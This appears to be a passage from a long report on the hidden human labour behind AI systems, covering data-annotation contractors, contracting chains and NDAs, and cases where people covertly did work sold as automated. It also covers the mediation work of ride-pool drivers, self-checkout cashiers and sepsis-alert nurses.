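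These firms depend on a few large clients. Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor now wants ordinary companies as customers too, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it is seeking Chinese AI developers.

The advertised rates can be striking. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. A job board's figures give a broader picture. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rate that each platform advertised as of 4 December 2026:

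| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These are advertised rates, and $180 an hour brings in little if there are only three hours of work. Part of the spread arises because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in the typical category of work. For red-teaming, the overall median was $90 an hour, with Mercor at $50 and AfterQuery at $150. Some of these jobs surely differ more than their titles suggest. Secrecy may also keep the gaps wide, because workers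 who can't discuss their projects have trouble comparing them.

### How a project runs

One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, a content marketer he calls Katya, had her job interview on camera with an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a contract that came with a background check and monitoring software to install on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal replies and rubrics. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". She enjoyed the work and the pay was good, but after two days the project stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. The next offer arrived at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

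Much of this stopping and starting comes from the way developers buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, for example, and pays a firm like Mercor to recruit chemists. The chemists work until they have produced a batch, then wait while the developer tests how the new data affects the model. The developer may then ask for slightly different data, request only organic chemists, or go to another supplier. If the new tasks take longer than the supplier allowed for in its price, it cuts the pay or demands faster work. Because the workers are contractors, keeping thousands of them waiting costs the supplier almost nothing.

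About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor told them in November 2025 that the project was closing. Mercor then invited them to a new project at $16 an hour, which turned out to be the same job. The help channels were gone, and workers could no longer message one another directly. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job.

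Mercor's monitoring program, Insightful, records what contractors do on their computers, and the company can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and to stop people from using AI to do the tasks. When one retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, the pressure led her to switch the program off and get help from chatbots, though the client was paying for work done without AI. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to train the company's AI.

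The more than 30 interviews can't show how common each experience is. Some people do well, including a playwright Dzieza spoke to who was making $10,000 a month. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes high pay alongside very little security.

Lawyers and screenwriters on these projects may know as little about the purpose of their work as the annotators in Sofia did. If they discover who the client is, their contracts forbid them from telling anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say only that they provided expertise in some field to improve models for "a top AI lab". Matthew McMullen, an executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down, because workers can't use experience they can't prove to ask for more.

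### Whether machines are taking over the work

Models can now write rubrics, grade answers and produce practice data, so it's reasonable to ask how long developers will keep paying people to do this work. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written by doctors with rubrics written by models. They trained a small model on several thousand medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8 per cent when trained with the doctors' rubrics and about the same, 35.9 per cent, when trained with rubrics that another model had written after seeing a good reference answer. It scored only 32.0 per cent when the model-written rubrics were produced without reference answers, and 23.9 per cent when the grader gave a mark out of ten without a rubric.

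A model could therefore take over the doctors' job of writing criteria, as long as experts or a stronger model first supplied good reference answers. If experts supply them, the human work has only moved to an earlier step.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models without examples to follow wrote rubrics that didn't closely resemble human ones. On medical questions they missed fine-grained criteria that required clinical knowledge, and they came closer when they could consult rubrics for similar questions. This seems to contradict the result above, but a rubric can differ from a doctor's and still train a model well. Gunjal and colleagues measured how well rubrics worked in training, which matters more to a developer than resemblance.

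In *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed the marks that three models had given to 100 pieces of writing, and accepted both the mark and the main reasons for it 90.3 per cent of the time. However, the experts saw the model's mark and reasons before deciding, and it is easier to accept a plausible explanation than to arrive at the same mark independently.

*iRULER* (2026) compared a model grader's scores with those of two university writing tutors, using a variant of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement on total scores was 0.88 when the model had a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73. A grader can therefore match the tutors' total while disagreeing with them on some criteria, which is a problem when training rewards each criterion separately.

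Today's models are stronger than those in these experiments, so they probably make fewer mistakes as graders, but the answers they grade have improved too. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics automatically, warns that flaws in models' answers will become subtler. It recommends that experts always review the generated rubrics, which it says still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing them from scratch. *Xpertbench* (2026) calibrates the model grader with examples of expert assessments. Both methods reduce the expert time needed per answer but still require some.

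Data companies warn that training on AI-generated data gradually degrades a model, a problem researchers call model collapse. Developers still use such data on purpose. At Scale AI, for example, a grader checks each of the 16 AI-generated answers per prompt against a rubric before the model learns from it. But when a contractor pastes in a chatbot's reply, the developer receives AI-generated text labeled as human and has no reason to treat it with extra suspicion.

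Mercor spends three times as much on inference, meaning running AI models, as on employees' salaries, according to Foody's November announcement. Those salaries go to Mercor's own staff of a little over 400 people, not to the experts in its network, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is replacing the experts. Even if staff earned an average of $500,000 a year, a deliberately high guess, their salaries would total $200 million and inference $600 million. Payments to experts, at $4 million a day, total about $1.46 billion a year. Some of the inference spending presumably goes to running interviewers like Melvin, so software may be replacing recruiters and supervisors faster than the experts they manage.

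Spending on experts has grown. Mercor was paying out just over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, well under half the later figure. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, and that data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs. These figures don't measure the share of training that people do, since human work can grow in total while machines do a larger part of each project. Hiring more lawyers also doesn't help annotators who used to draw boxes around cars in images.

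Foody argues that people will remain necessary because models lack working knowledge. In an earlier post, *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* (2026), he compared models to talented new graduates who will fail if a company doesn't train them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a firm's procedures and standards often don't appear in public text that a model could learn from. Mary Gray, co-author of *Ghost Work*, doubts that technologists can manage alone, but for a different reason. She told Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, that nobody in technology research has trained to study how people interact.

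How far a model can replace raters also depends on why the developer uses them. A model can replace raters who only apply the developer's written standard if it applies that standard equally well. But when raters' choices are supposed to show what people want, as in the Anthropic project, a model can only predict those choices, and the developer still has to ask people whether the predictions are right.

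Individual workers can lose their jobs even while the industry grows. One of Dzieza's interviewees, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had a year of steady work writing questions that models couldn't answer and rubrics for grading the answers. Late in 2025 the models began finding the right papers, no matter how obscure the theory or language he asked about. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and his colleagues' output fell too. The project then ended. When he looked for another project, the platforms wanted medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and five months later he still had no work.

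## How human work comes to look like automation

A customer can use an AI product for years without learning that people label its data, grade its answers or do part of its work. A company may lie about this, but the work can also stay hidden because of the way programmers order it, the contracts between firms, the sales pitch, and the habit of leaving small tasks to users.

### People behind a function call

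Amazon Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 as a website where clients posted small tasks and workers picked the ones they wanted. Programmers could also post tasks from their own code through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to request something from another. The code sent out a photograph, a question and a price, and collected the answer later. Elsewhere in the program, a line such as "label = classify(photo)" would look the same whether software or a person supplied the label.

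Amazon was open about the human work behind Mechanical Turk. It launched the service with the slogan "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), and the home page offered "Human intelligence through an API." The programmers who paid for the answers therefore knew that people had produced them, though they learned very little about those people. Users of the finished product might not know that people were involved.

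Lilly Irani spent four years taking part in crowdsourcing and observing it. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork*, she argues that hiding workers behind code and spreadsheets let clients think of themselves as innovators rather than as managers of global data factories. A programmer who uses 500 people through an API sees a column of answers and doesn't have to deal with their complaints, as someone employing 500 people in a building would. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) complained that programmers often treat the people doing these tasks as just another API call.

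Clients' beliefs about themselves are hard to measure, so this part of Irani's argument is an interpretation. The practical effects are easier to check. Workers on the site couldn't see who their employers were, what project a task belonged to, or who else was working on it. Irani and Silberman ran a separate tool, Turkopticon, to give workers some of that information about clients.

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri wrote about a wider range of platforms in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, summarise ghost work as the undervalued human labour, bought in short on-demand tasks, that builds and maintains automated websites and apps. One of Gray and Suri's examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. When the app asks him for a selfie, the software can't match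 it to the photograph on file. Unknown to the driver and his waiting passenger, the two pictures go to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man.

Like Tubaro and colleagues, Gray and Suri expect the demand for such work to last, because developers move on to a harder task once software can do the old one. Gray, Suri and their colleagues also found that crowd workers, who appear isolated when seen through an API, helped one another find good tasks and avoid bad clients. The platforms benefited from this articulation work without paying for it.

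Their argument is about the demand for human work in general, so people doing any particular kind of work can take little comfort from it. In August 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close on 30 September. It gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which notes that AI now does some of the simple tasks the site once offered. More than 500,000 workers had signed up over the years, including Krystal Kauffman, who turned to the site in 2015 when illness forced her to work from home. Kauffman points out in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that many people relied on the site as a full-time job, although Amazon maintained that it had never intended the site to provide one.

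### The contracting chain

A contracting chain is the series of firms and platforms between an AI developer and the person who does the data work. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, used public sources to trace the chains of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that the five companies together use at least 30 intermediaries, and that Amazon alone uses 18.

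Cloud companies have combined the chain with the programmer's interface. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) describes how customers of Amazon's cloud could add human reviewers to their software, from Mechanical Turk or from an outside vendor in Amazon's online marketplace. Amazon checked the vendors' security and whether their employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, but SOMO found no indication that it checked working conditions. Amazon closed this review service to new customers in July 2026, but Google and Microsoft also offer data work through their clouds.

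The vendors have strong reasons to keep a client's secrets. SOMO found that a single client can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient. The timing alone doesn't prove that the pay rise was the cause, but other vendors would still have noticed it. Google and Meta have both replied, when workers have taken them to court, that the vendor is the employer.

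Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, tried to map the African part of these supply chains. The team included members of the African Content Moderators Union, whose knowledge was essential because companies change their names and describe their business vaguely. They identified 17 firms. Ten had operations in Africa at the time, across 43 of its 55 countries, and some of the others hired Africans to work remotely without opening a local office. Most of the clients were American or European. Some firms described everything they did as "call centre services", so a search for data-labelling companies would miss them.

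The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the news site Rest of World that even people he interviews at large companies sometimes don't know how many such workers the company has. His comment appeared in a 2025 report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Job titles can also hide the work. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former workers use European data-protection law to request their files from two outsourcing firms, Teleperformance and Sama. Four obtained employment documents. One worker, W1, was a "Swahili customer service representative" on paper and had been told during hiring that the job was translation, but actually moderated content. A document listing another worker's duties at Sama included "monitoring reports of abuse on the site" but not the words "content moderation".

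Two of the workers, both from Sama, also obtained copies of their NDAs. These covered information about employees and anything related to the company's operations, which in practice includes a worker's own hours and tasks. The obligation lasted five years after the job ended, and Sama could ask a court to enforce it. Two agreements from one company can't show what is normal in the industry, but they are better evidence of what such clauses contain than a worker's memory of an agreement signed years ago.

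The union also circulated a questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Nearly all were content moderators, and most of those who gave a location were in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 42 named strict confidentiality agreements and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. These shares may not hold for the whole workforce, because most respondents no longer had a job and a union's contacts may be unhappier than other workers. Still, more people named fear than the agreements, and an employee on a three-month contract has reason to keep quiet even without an NDA.

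Workers' silence also limits what researchers can find out. When the labour-rights group Equidem approached data workers for interviews, 75 out of 105 in Colombia (71 per cent) declined, as did 68 out of 110 in Kenya (62 per cent). Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, report that local organisers blamed NDAs. People turn down interviews for many reasons, but refusal rates this high mean that published accounts come from a minority of workers, who may have worse stories than the rest or less to lose.

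Workers can't always pass on the client's name, because nobody tells them. Dias found a project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage, for a client she couldn't identify. Under Appen's terms, workers must not discuss confidential information in outside chat groups, where they might compare notes and work out who the client is.

### When secrecy protects someone

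Companies have a good argument for some of this confidentiality. Data workers may handle medical records, private messages or an unreleased product, and the people in those records would want the workers bound by a strict contract. Tighanimine and colleagues accept that confidentiality procedures can also come with training and instructions that make the work more manageable.

Workers need secrecy too. A moderator who removes a violent group's posts has good reason to stay anonymous, and someone who writes sexual messages for a living may not want the neighbours to know. Researchers who criticise NDAs also keep their own sources anonymous. The union's questionnaire was anonymous, and journalists often change workers' names.

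The same agreement can protect a customer's data and prevent the customer from learning who sees it. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) spoke to "Grace", who worked for Sama in Nairobi on Meta's AI systems. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported on intimate recordings captured by Meta's camera glasses and on how little Meta disclosed about their use. Grace says Meta's tasks disappeared from the workers' screens that night, and that a hunt for the source of the leak followed. In April Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant after Meta gave notice to end the work. Grace and several colleagues heard that the article was the reason. Neither company replied to Arends.

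Forbidding Grace to share a recording protects the person wearing the glasses and everyone in the picture. But if she also cannot mention that people watch such recordings, those same people cannot object. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee propose limiting NDAs to proprietary data, which would leave workers free to discuss their conditions. The Sama agreements would not meet that standard. A company could also announce that contractors review some recordings, and roughly how many, without exposing any customer or worker.

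### What vendors choose to show

Companies that sell human judgement to developers can use their workforce as a selling point. Amazon advertised "over 500,000 independent contractors", and Surge AI advertises its Supreme Court litigators. A developer that uses such people has less reason to mention them when it sells the finished system, because there they can be an embarrassment.

Gemma Newlands analysed this choice, which she calls strategic visibility, in *Lifting the Curtain* (2021), a study of companies that sell AI as a service to other businesses. When a vendor's own paid workers prepare the data, check the results or impersonate the software, the vendor can hide them, and regularly does. It can't hide the human work when the client has to help train the system, for instance when the client's staff correct its mistakes. The vendor then has to explain the limitations of a product it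 has advertised as intelligent.

Investors are further from the work than clients are, and they may reward the "AI" label. Williams and Miceli blame pressure from venture capitalists for much of the impersonation. They cite a London investment firm that looked at 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in 40 per cent of them. Williams and Miceli take this as a sign of how much human labour is concealed, but it is better evidence of exaggeration, since a start-up without AI may be running ordinary software.

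### Work passed to users

A company can also reduce its paid work by giving some of it to the people who use the product. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi call this heteromation. Unlike automation, which is supposed to remove people from a process, heteromation depends on them for essential steps and gives them little or no reward. In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) stress the contradiction that the technology needs human labour to produce value, yet makes that labour seem worth less. They study supermarket self-checkout, which moves the cashier's scanning to unpaid customers.

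The original version of reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, showed each visitor two distorted words. The system already had the answer to one, which served as the test. The other came from a scanned book, and software had failed to read it. When enough visitors typed the same answer for that word, it became the transcription. Each visitor thought they were just logging in to a website, but they were also doing a few seconds of data work.

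Williams and Miceli count both film ratings and clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button as labour. Many readers will find this odd, especially since the person clicking may get better recommendations in return. The claim is more convincing when people can't refuse. Drivers who deliver parcels for Amazon through contractors have to work with AI cameras monitoring them for infractions such as speeding or yawning. The recordings also help improve the camera system, but neither the drivers' job descriptions nor their consent forms mention training AI.

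### Is a person doing the machine's job?

Almost every AI product has human work behind it, so a claim of automation can be true even when people are involved. Two useful questions are what share of live cases a person handles and whether the system needs that person's work before it can return a result.

| Kind of work | Share of live cases a person handles | Does the result wait? |
|---|---|---|
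| Ordinary labelling | None, or a sample checked afterwards | No |
| Help with exceptions | A minority | Yes, in those cases |
| Full substitution | Most or all | Yes |

Telling the user about the people involved doesn't change the kind of work they do, but it determines whether the arrangement is a service with people in it or a deception.

Amazon's Just Walk Out, a system for shops without checkouts, shows why the share is not enough. Cameras and sensors follow each shopper, detect what they take from the shelves, and charge them after they leave. In 2024 The Information reported that a team of about 1,000 people in India had to review roughly 70 per cent of transactions in 2022. Moradi and colleagues recount that Amazon denied the system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" and described the staff's job as ordinary labelling and annotation. The company also acknowledged that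 they checked a small minority of visits in which the software couldn't determine with confidence what someone had bought.

The two accounts disagree about the share and about what a "review" was. Suppose 1,000 shoppers used the system. If the software charged them all and staff later watched 700 of the recordings to create training examples, the staff were labelling data, however many of them there were. If 700 receipts had to wait until someone had watched the video, staff were completing the checkout. The 70 per cent figure fits either case, or a mixture. Counting the receipts that waited for a person, and those that a person changed, would do far more to settle the dispute.

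Nate, a shopping app, promised to let users buy an item from any online shop with one tap, using AI to fill in the forms. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that he claimed automation rates above 90 per cent when the true rate was effectively zero, and that workers in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. According to the indictment, he also restricted employees' access to the internal figures on automation.

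If the allegations are true, Nate's work was full substitution. But start-ups commonly and legally do a job by hand while they find out whether anyone wants the service. The alleged crime was telling investors that the technology already worked. Shoppers also lost something, because people they didn't know about were handling their orders.

Secrecy matters more when customers tell the "machine" things they wouldn't tell a person. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, labelled pornography for part of each day, then started a second job writing the messages sent by AI sex chatbots. He told the reporter Jason Koebler that he had to play men or women depending on the customer, and that software prompted him to switch personas. He suspected that the people writing to him were lonely Americans. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) gives one man's account, so it can't show how many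 "AI companions" are people. Williams and Miceli mention a less intimate case, in which workers in Madagascar watched security-camera feeds day and night for clients who had bought "smart" cameras.

The human work behind driverless taxis is closer to help with exceptions, though it can look large or small depending on whether it is measured by distance or time. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, then one of the main American operators, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, its chief executive, replied that cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. These figures can both be true. A five-mile trip at 15 miles an hour takes 20 minutes, and 3 per cent of that is 36 seconds, enough for one or two short exchanges. People would then be helping for a small part of the time but on nearly every trip.

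Waymo, its largest rival, says its cars send questions to remote staff, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car's software stays in control of the driving. Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of these staff work in the Philippines, and that they guide the cars rather than drive them.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked at once that a backlog built up. Waymo said this delayed some responses and added to the congestion. A low average share of human help can therefore hide how many people the service needs on its worst day.

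At least one company selling household robots tells buyers that a person may do some of the work. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 robot Neo in October 2025, it said the robot couldn't yet do every chore by itself. For chores Neo couldn't do, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would operate the robot remotely and see the home through its cameras. The employee does the whole job during that session, but the owner has agreed to it and can choose when it happens.

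The sessions also produce recordings from which the robot can learn to do the chore alone. Moradi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in ride-hailing and delivery, which Janet Vertesi and colleagues call "pre-automation". A firm hires people on insecure terms, collects data on how they work, and invests in technology to replace them. Neo's buyers know about the operator, and the operator presumably knows what the recordings are for, but many of the drivers and couriers may not know that their data is used to train their replacements.

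## Mediation between automated decisions and the people they affect

Drivers and cashiers, like the clerk at the bank's branch counter, mediate face to face, whereas a company can keep a remote operator out of its customers' sight. A person may be needed to make a decision acceptable even when the software has made no mistake.

Ehrlich and Cash (1999) studied librarians and customer support analysts, and found that customers, employers and even the workers' own managers often couldn't see their expertise. Their paper, *The Invisible World of Intermediaries*, disagreed with the many observers in the 1990s who expected computer networks to make go-betweens unnecessary. In *The Road Ahead*, for instance, Bill Gates described salespeople, stockbrokers and travel agents as "friction" between consumers and producers. As Nardi summarises Ehrlich and Cash's argument, designers assumed that users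 only needed a connection to the information, when they often needed help making sense of it. Someone with a broken printer, for example, may have the whole manual and still not know which page applies.

Ehrlich and Cash expected "new intermediaries" that could be people, software or both. A language model can now explain a manual in plain words, but explaining a decision may not resolve people's objections to it. A passenger may understand why the route has changed and still object to arriving late, and someone has to deal with the objection.

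### A detour the software got right

Suppose a shared van is carrying two passengers when a third person nearby asks for a ride. Picking her up delays each passenger by 6 minutes but saves her a 20-minute wait for the next van. Together the three people save 8 minutes, so software that minimises total delay should send the van to fetch her, even though the two passengers on board lose time.

Shucle, a South Korean service run by Hyundai Motor Group, pools passengers into shared rides. Its software matches riders, plans the route, orders the stops and estimates arrival times, and it revises the plan as requests come in. The drivers, who are employees, carry out the plan. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for 40 to 60 minutes each and identified four things they do when the software's decision clashes with what a passenger expects.

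The first is to anticipate trouble. Drivers judged how passengers would react to each delay or change in the order of stops, and expected more complaints about a long detour than a short one. They made these judgements while driving, sometimes before the passenger had got in. When a detour appeared on the screen, one driver would start watching the passenger in the rear-view mirror.

When passengers got annoyed, the drivers put up with it. One driver described apologising "like I'm the one who's late" when the arrival time slips and the passenger starts huffing. Otherwise, the driver said, passengers would delete the app and never come back. Drivers also have a reason to placate passengers because passengers' ratings count towards their evaluation.

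Passengers also wanted explanations. The drivers had little training in how the software makes decisions and little access to the reasons for them, so they pieced together plausible explanations from experience and whatever they could see. One driver would say that another passenger had joined, and a second would say that this was the most efficient route overall. A driver can observe that a passenger has joined but can't check the calculation behind the route, so a driver who calls the route efficient is vouching for the software's mistake if it has made one.

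Finally, drivers adjusted how they carried out the decision. They took shortcuts, or let people out near the designated stop instead of at it. One admitted to speeding when delays built up. Speeding may please a late passenger, but it puts everyone in the vehicle and on the road at greater risk, so an operator has good reason to find out about this kind of mediation and stop it.

Sohn and colleagues call all this frontstage mediation work. They take "frontstage" from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre where the audience sees only part of what goes on. Unlike patchwork, this work is needed even when the software works as intended, as it was for Shucle's drivers.

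### Who sees the driver's work

The passenger sees the driver but not the software, so tends to hold the driver responsible for the detour. The operator records the software's decisions but not the driver's efforts to make them tolerable. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a double asymmetry of visibility, in which the worker is easy to see but the work is missing from performance figures, system logs and job descriptions. This asymmetry affects the four practices differently.

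| Practice | What the passenger notices | What the operator's records show |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating trouble | Nothing | Nothing |
| Absorbing frustration | An apology, but not the effort behind it | Nothing, except perhaps a better rating |
| Explaining | An explanation, but not that the driver had to piece it together | Nothing |
| Adjusting | A shortcut or a more convenient stop | Perhaps a deviation from the plan, without the reason |

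Stopping the van in the wrong place at a passenger's request is the only practice likely to leave a direct trace, and it can get the driver into trouble because the log may show the stop without showing that a passenger asked for it.

The operator also loses information about its own product, because fewer complaints reach the people who could change the software as drivers get better at mediating. If a driver calms a passenger who is irritated by a detour, and the passenger leaves a good rating, nobody at the company learns that the detour was irritating.

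The study is small, and Sohn and colleagues present the concept as preliminary. They recruited partly through on-site managers, who may have steered them towards certain drivers. The interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the service's launch in 2021, and the software may have changed a good deal since. The researchers chose ride-pooling because it regularly produces this kind of friction, with driver and passengers in the same vehicle. A food courier, who meets the customer for a few seconds at the door, probably has less friction to manage.

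### Blaming the machine at self-checkout

Supermarket cashiers can blame the self-checkout machine, because shoppers can see it and know that it makes mistakes. Shucle's drivers mostly lack that option.

By one industry measure, 96 per cent of American grocery stores have self-checkout, and it handles 29 per cent of grocery transactions. Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states who had worked with the machines for at least a year. They found three changes in the job:

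- A cashier at an ordinary till serves one customer at a time, but an attendant at self-checkout may have to watch four or more stations at once.
- Attendants mostly meet customers when something has gone wrong, such as a scanning mistake, a false alarm from the weight sensor or a suspected theft.
- Ordinary tills have become more tiring, because people with a few items go to the machines and leave the cashiers with the overflowing trolleys. One worker spoke of customers with 400 items.

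Some cashiers liked the variety and the quiet spells at self-checkout, and some found standing by easier than scanning and bagging while a queue watched. Policing customers they were also supposed to serve was harder. One cashier went to help a customer who had rung up organic lemons by mistake. When she noticed two unpaid items in the bag and asked whether the customer wanted to pay for them, the customer swore at her.

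Cashiers had two main ways of avoiding such scenes. One was to blame the machine, which Moradi and colleagues call scapegoating. The manager of a health-food shop would run after people who left without paying and say something like "your card didn't go through." He didn't necessarily know whether they had forgotten to pay or meant to steal, and this way he didn't have to ask. Another cashier told customers that everything was automated and that he was only a sort of manual. They usually replied, "Stupid computers," which put them on the same side as him.

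The other technique, which Moradi and colleagues call hyperservicing, was to watch people while pretending to help them. A worker at a home-improvement store called it "customer servicing them to death." He and his colleagues would repeatedly ask a suspected thief what they were building and whether they had found everything, until the person abandoned the trolley and left. Hyperservicing requires more judgement from the cashier, who has no alert to react to and has to decide whom to suspect.

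Moradi and colleagues call these techniques relational patchwork because the cashiers are patching up relations between people. As with the Shucle drivers, the cashiers' success is hard to see afterwards. The shop's records might show a recovered payment, but not the tactful lie a cashier told to recover it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a technical failure, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. The driver who apologises for the software's detour is in a similar position, although nothing has failed. At self-checkout, the blame falls on the machine instead, sometimes for a correct alert. Moradi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which software suggested replies during conversations and people similarly held their partner less responsible when the conversation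 went badly.

Moradi and colleagues therefore predict that a self-checkout that made fewer mistakes would cause fewer disputes but would also take away the cashier's excuse. If everyone believes the machine is always right about theft, a cashier who responds to its alert is accusing the customer, however politely. Nobody has tested this prediction. Which effect is larger would depend on how many of today's disputes come from false alarms, and we can't determine that from the interviews.

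Ten of the 22 cashiers in the sample came through a workers' rights group or an online forum for discontented retail workers. To correct for this, the researchers recruited the other twelve through Facebook advertisements, and they noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups. But only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so the sample largely leaves out people whom self-checkout drove out of the job.

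### Carrying alerts to doctors

In a hospital, the person who receives the software's output may be a doctor with the authority to ignore it. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. At Duke University's hospital, about one in five admitted patients develops it, and about one in ten of those patients dies during the stay. An earlier warning system there had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications.

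Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) were part of the Duke team that built Sepsis Watch, which they describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, a model estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches the results on a tablet. If the risk is above 60 per cent, the patient appears in red and the nurse, who isn't allowed to diagnose sepsis, phones the emergency doctor in charge. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient without seeing the app.

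At that threshold the model had a positive predictive value of 20 per cent, so about eight in ten calls about red patients would concern someone who wasn't developing sepsis. This can be a sensible setting when a missed case may be fatal and a needless call takes a few minutes. But it meant that a nurse who followed the procedure correctly had to keep interrupting busy doctors, mostly for false alarms.

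The nurses also had to work from a screen without seeing the patients, whom the doctors may just have examined. Royer (2020) explains in a summary of *Repairing Innovation* that the calls also reversed the usual hierarchy, since a nurse was raising a diagnosis with a senior doctor. Some emergency doctors didn't regard sepsis as their department's priority and felt that the system hampered their professional discretion.

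The nurses also could not say why the software had flagged someone. The model gives no reasons for its scores, and the team had chosen not to prioritize explaining them, partly because experts often disagree about who has sepsis. WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes the nurse Dina Sarro on what happened when doctors asked for a reason: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

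The nurses got round this by reading the patient's chart before phoning the doctor. They could then present the whole clinical picture and answer the doctor's questions using evidence they both understood. The design team had not planned this step. The nurses also used their knowledge of the emergency team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk in which Sarro took part. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe all this as repair work, because a new system breaks existing working relationships and someone has to mend them. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which included a good deal of emotional labour.

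Shucle drivers and nurses both have to explain an output without knowing the reasons for it. A nurse can check an alert against the patient's chart, and the doctor can overrule her if the alert doesn't make sense. A driver can check a route only against experience. This may be why the nurses' improvisation looks like a gain in expertise, while some of the drivers' explanations are closer to guesswork.

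Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's output doesn't always need an explanation but a clinical decision does, and that turning an output into a decision takes a lot of work. Duke acknowledged part of that work by having two of the nurses help design the system and by creating a full-time post for someone to work with the frontline staff. Even so, while Sendak and colleagues report that the software was available 99.34 per cent of the time during the six-month pilot, they give no comparable figure for the hours that nurses spent reading charts and making calls.

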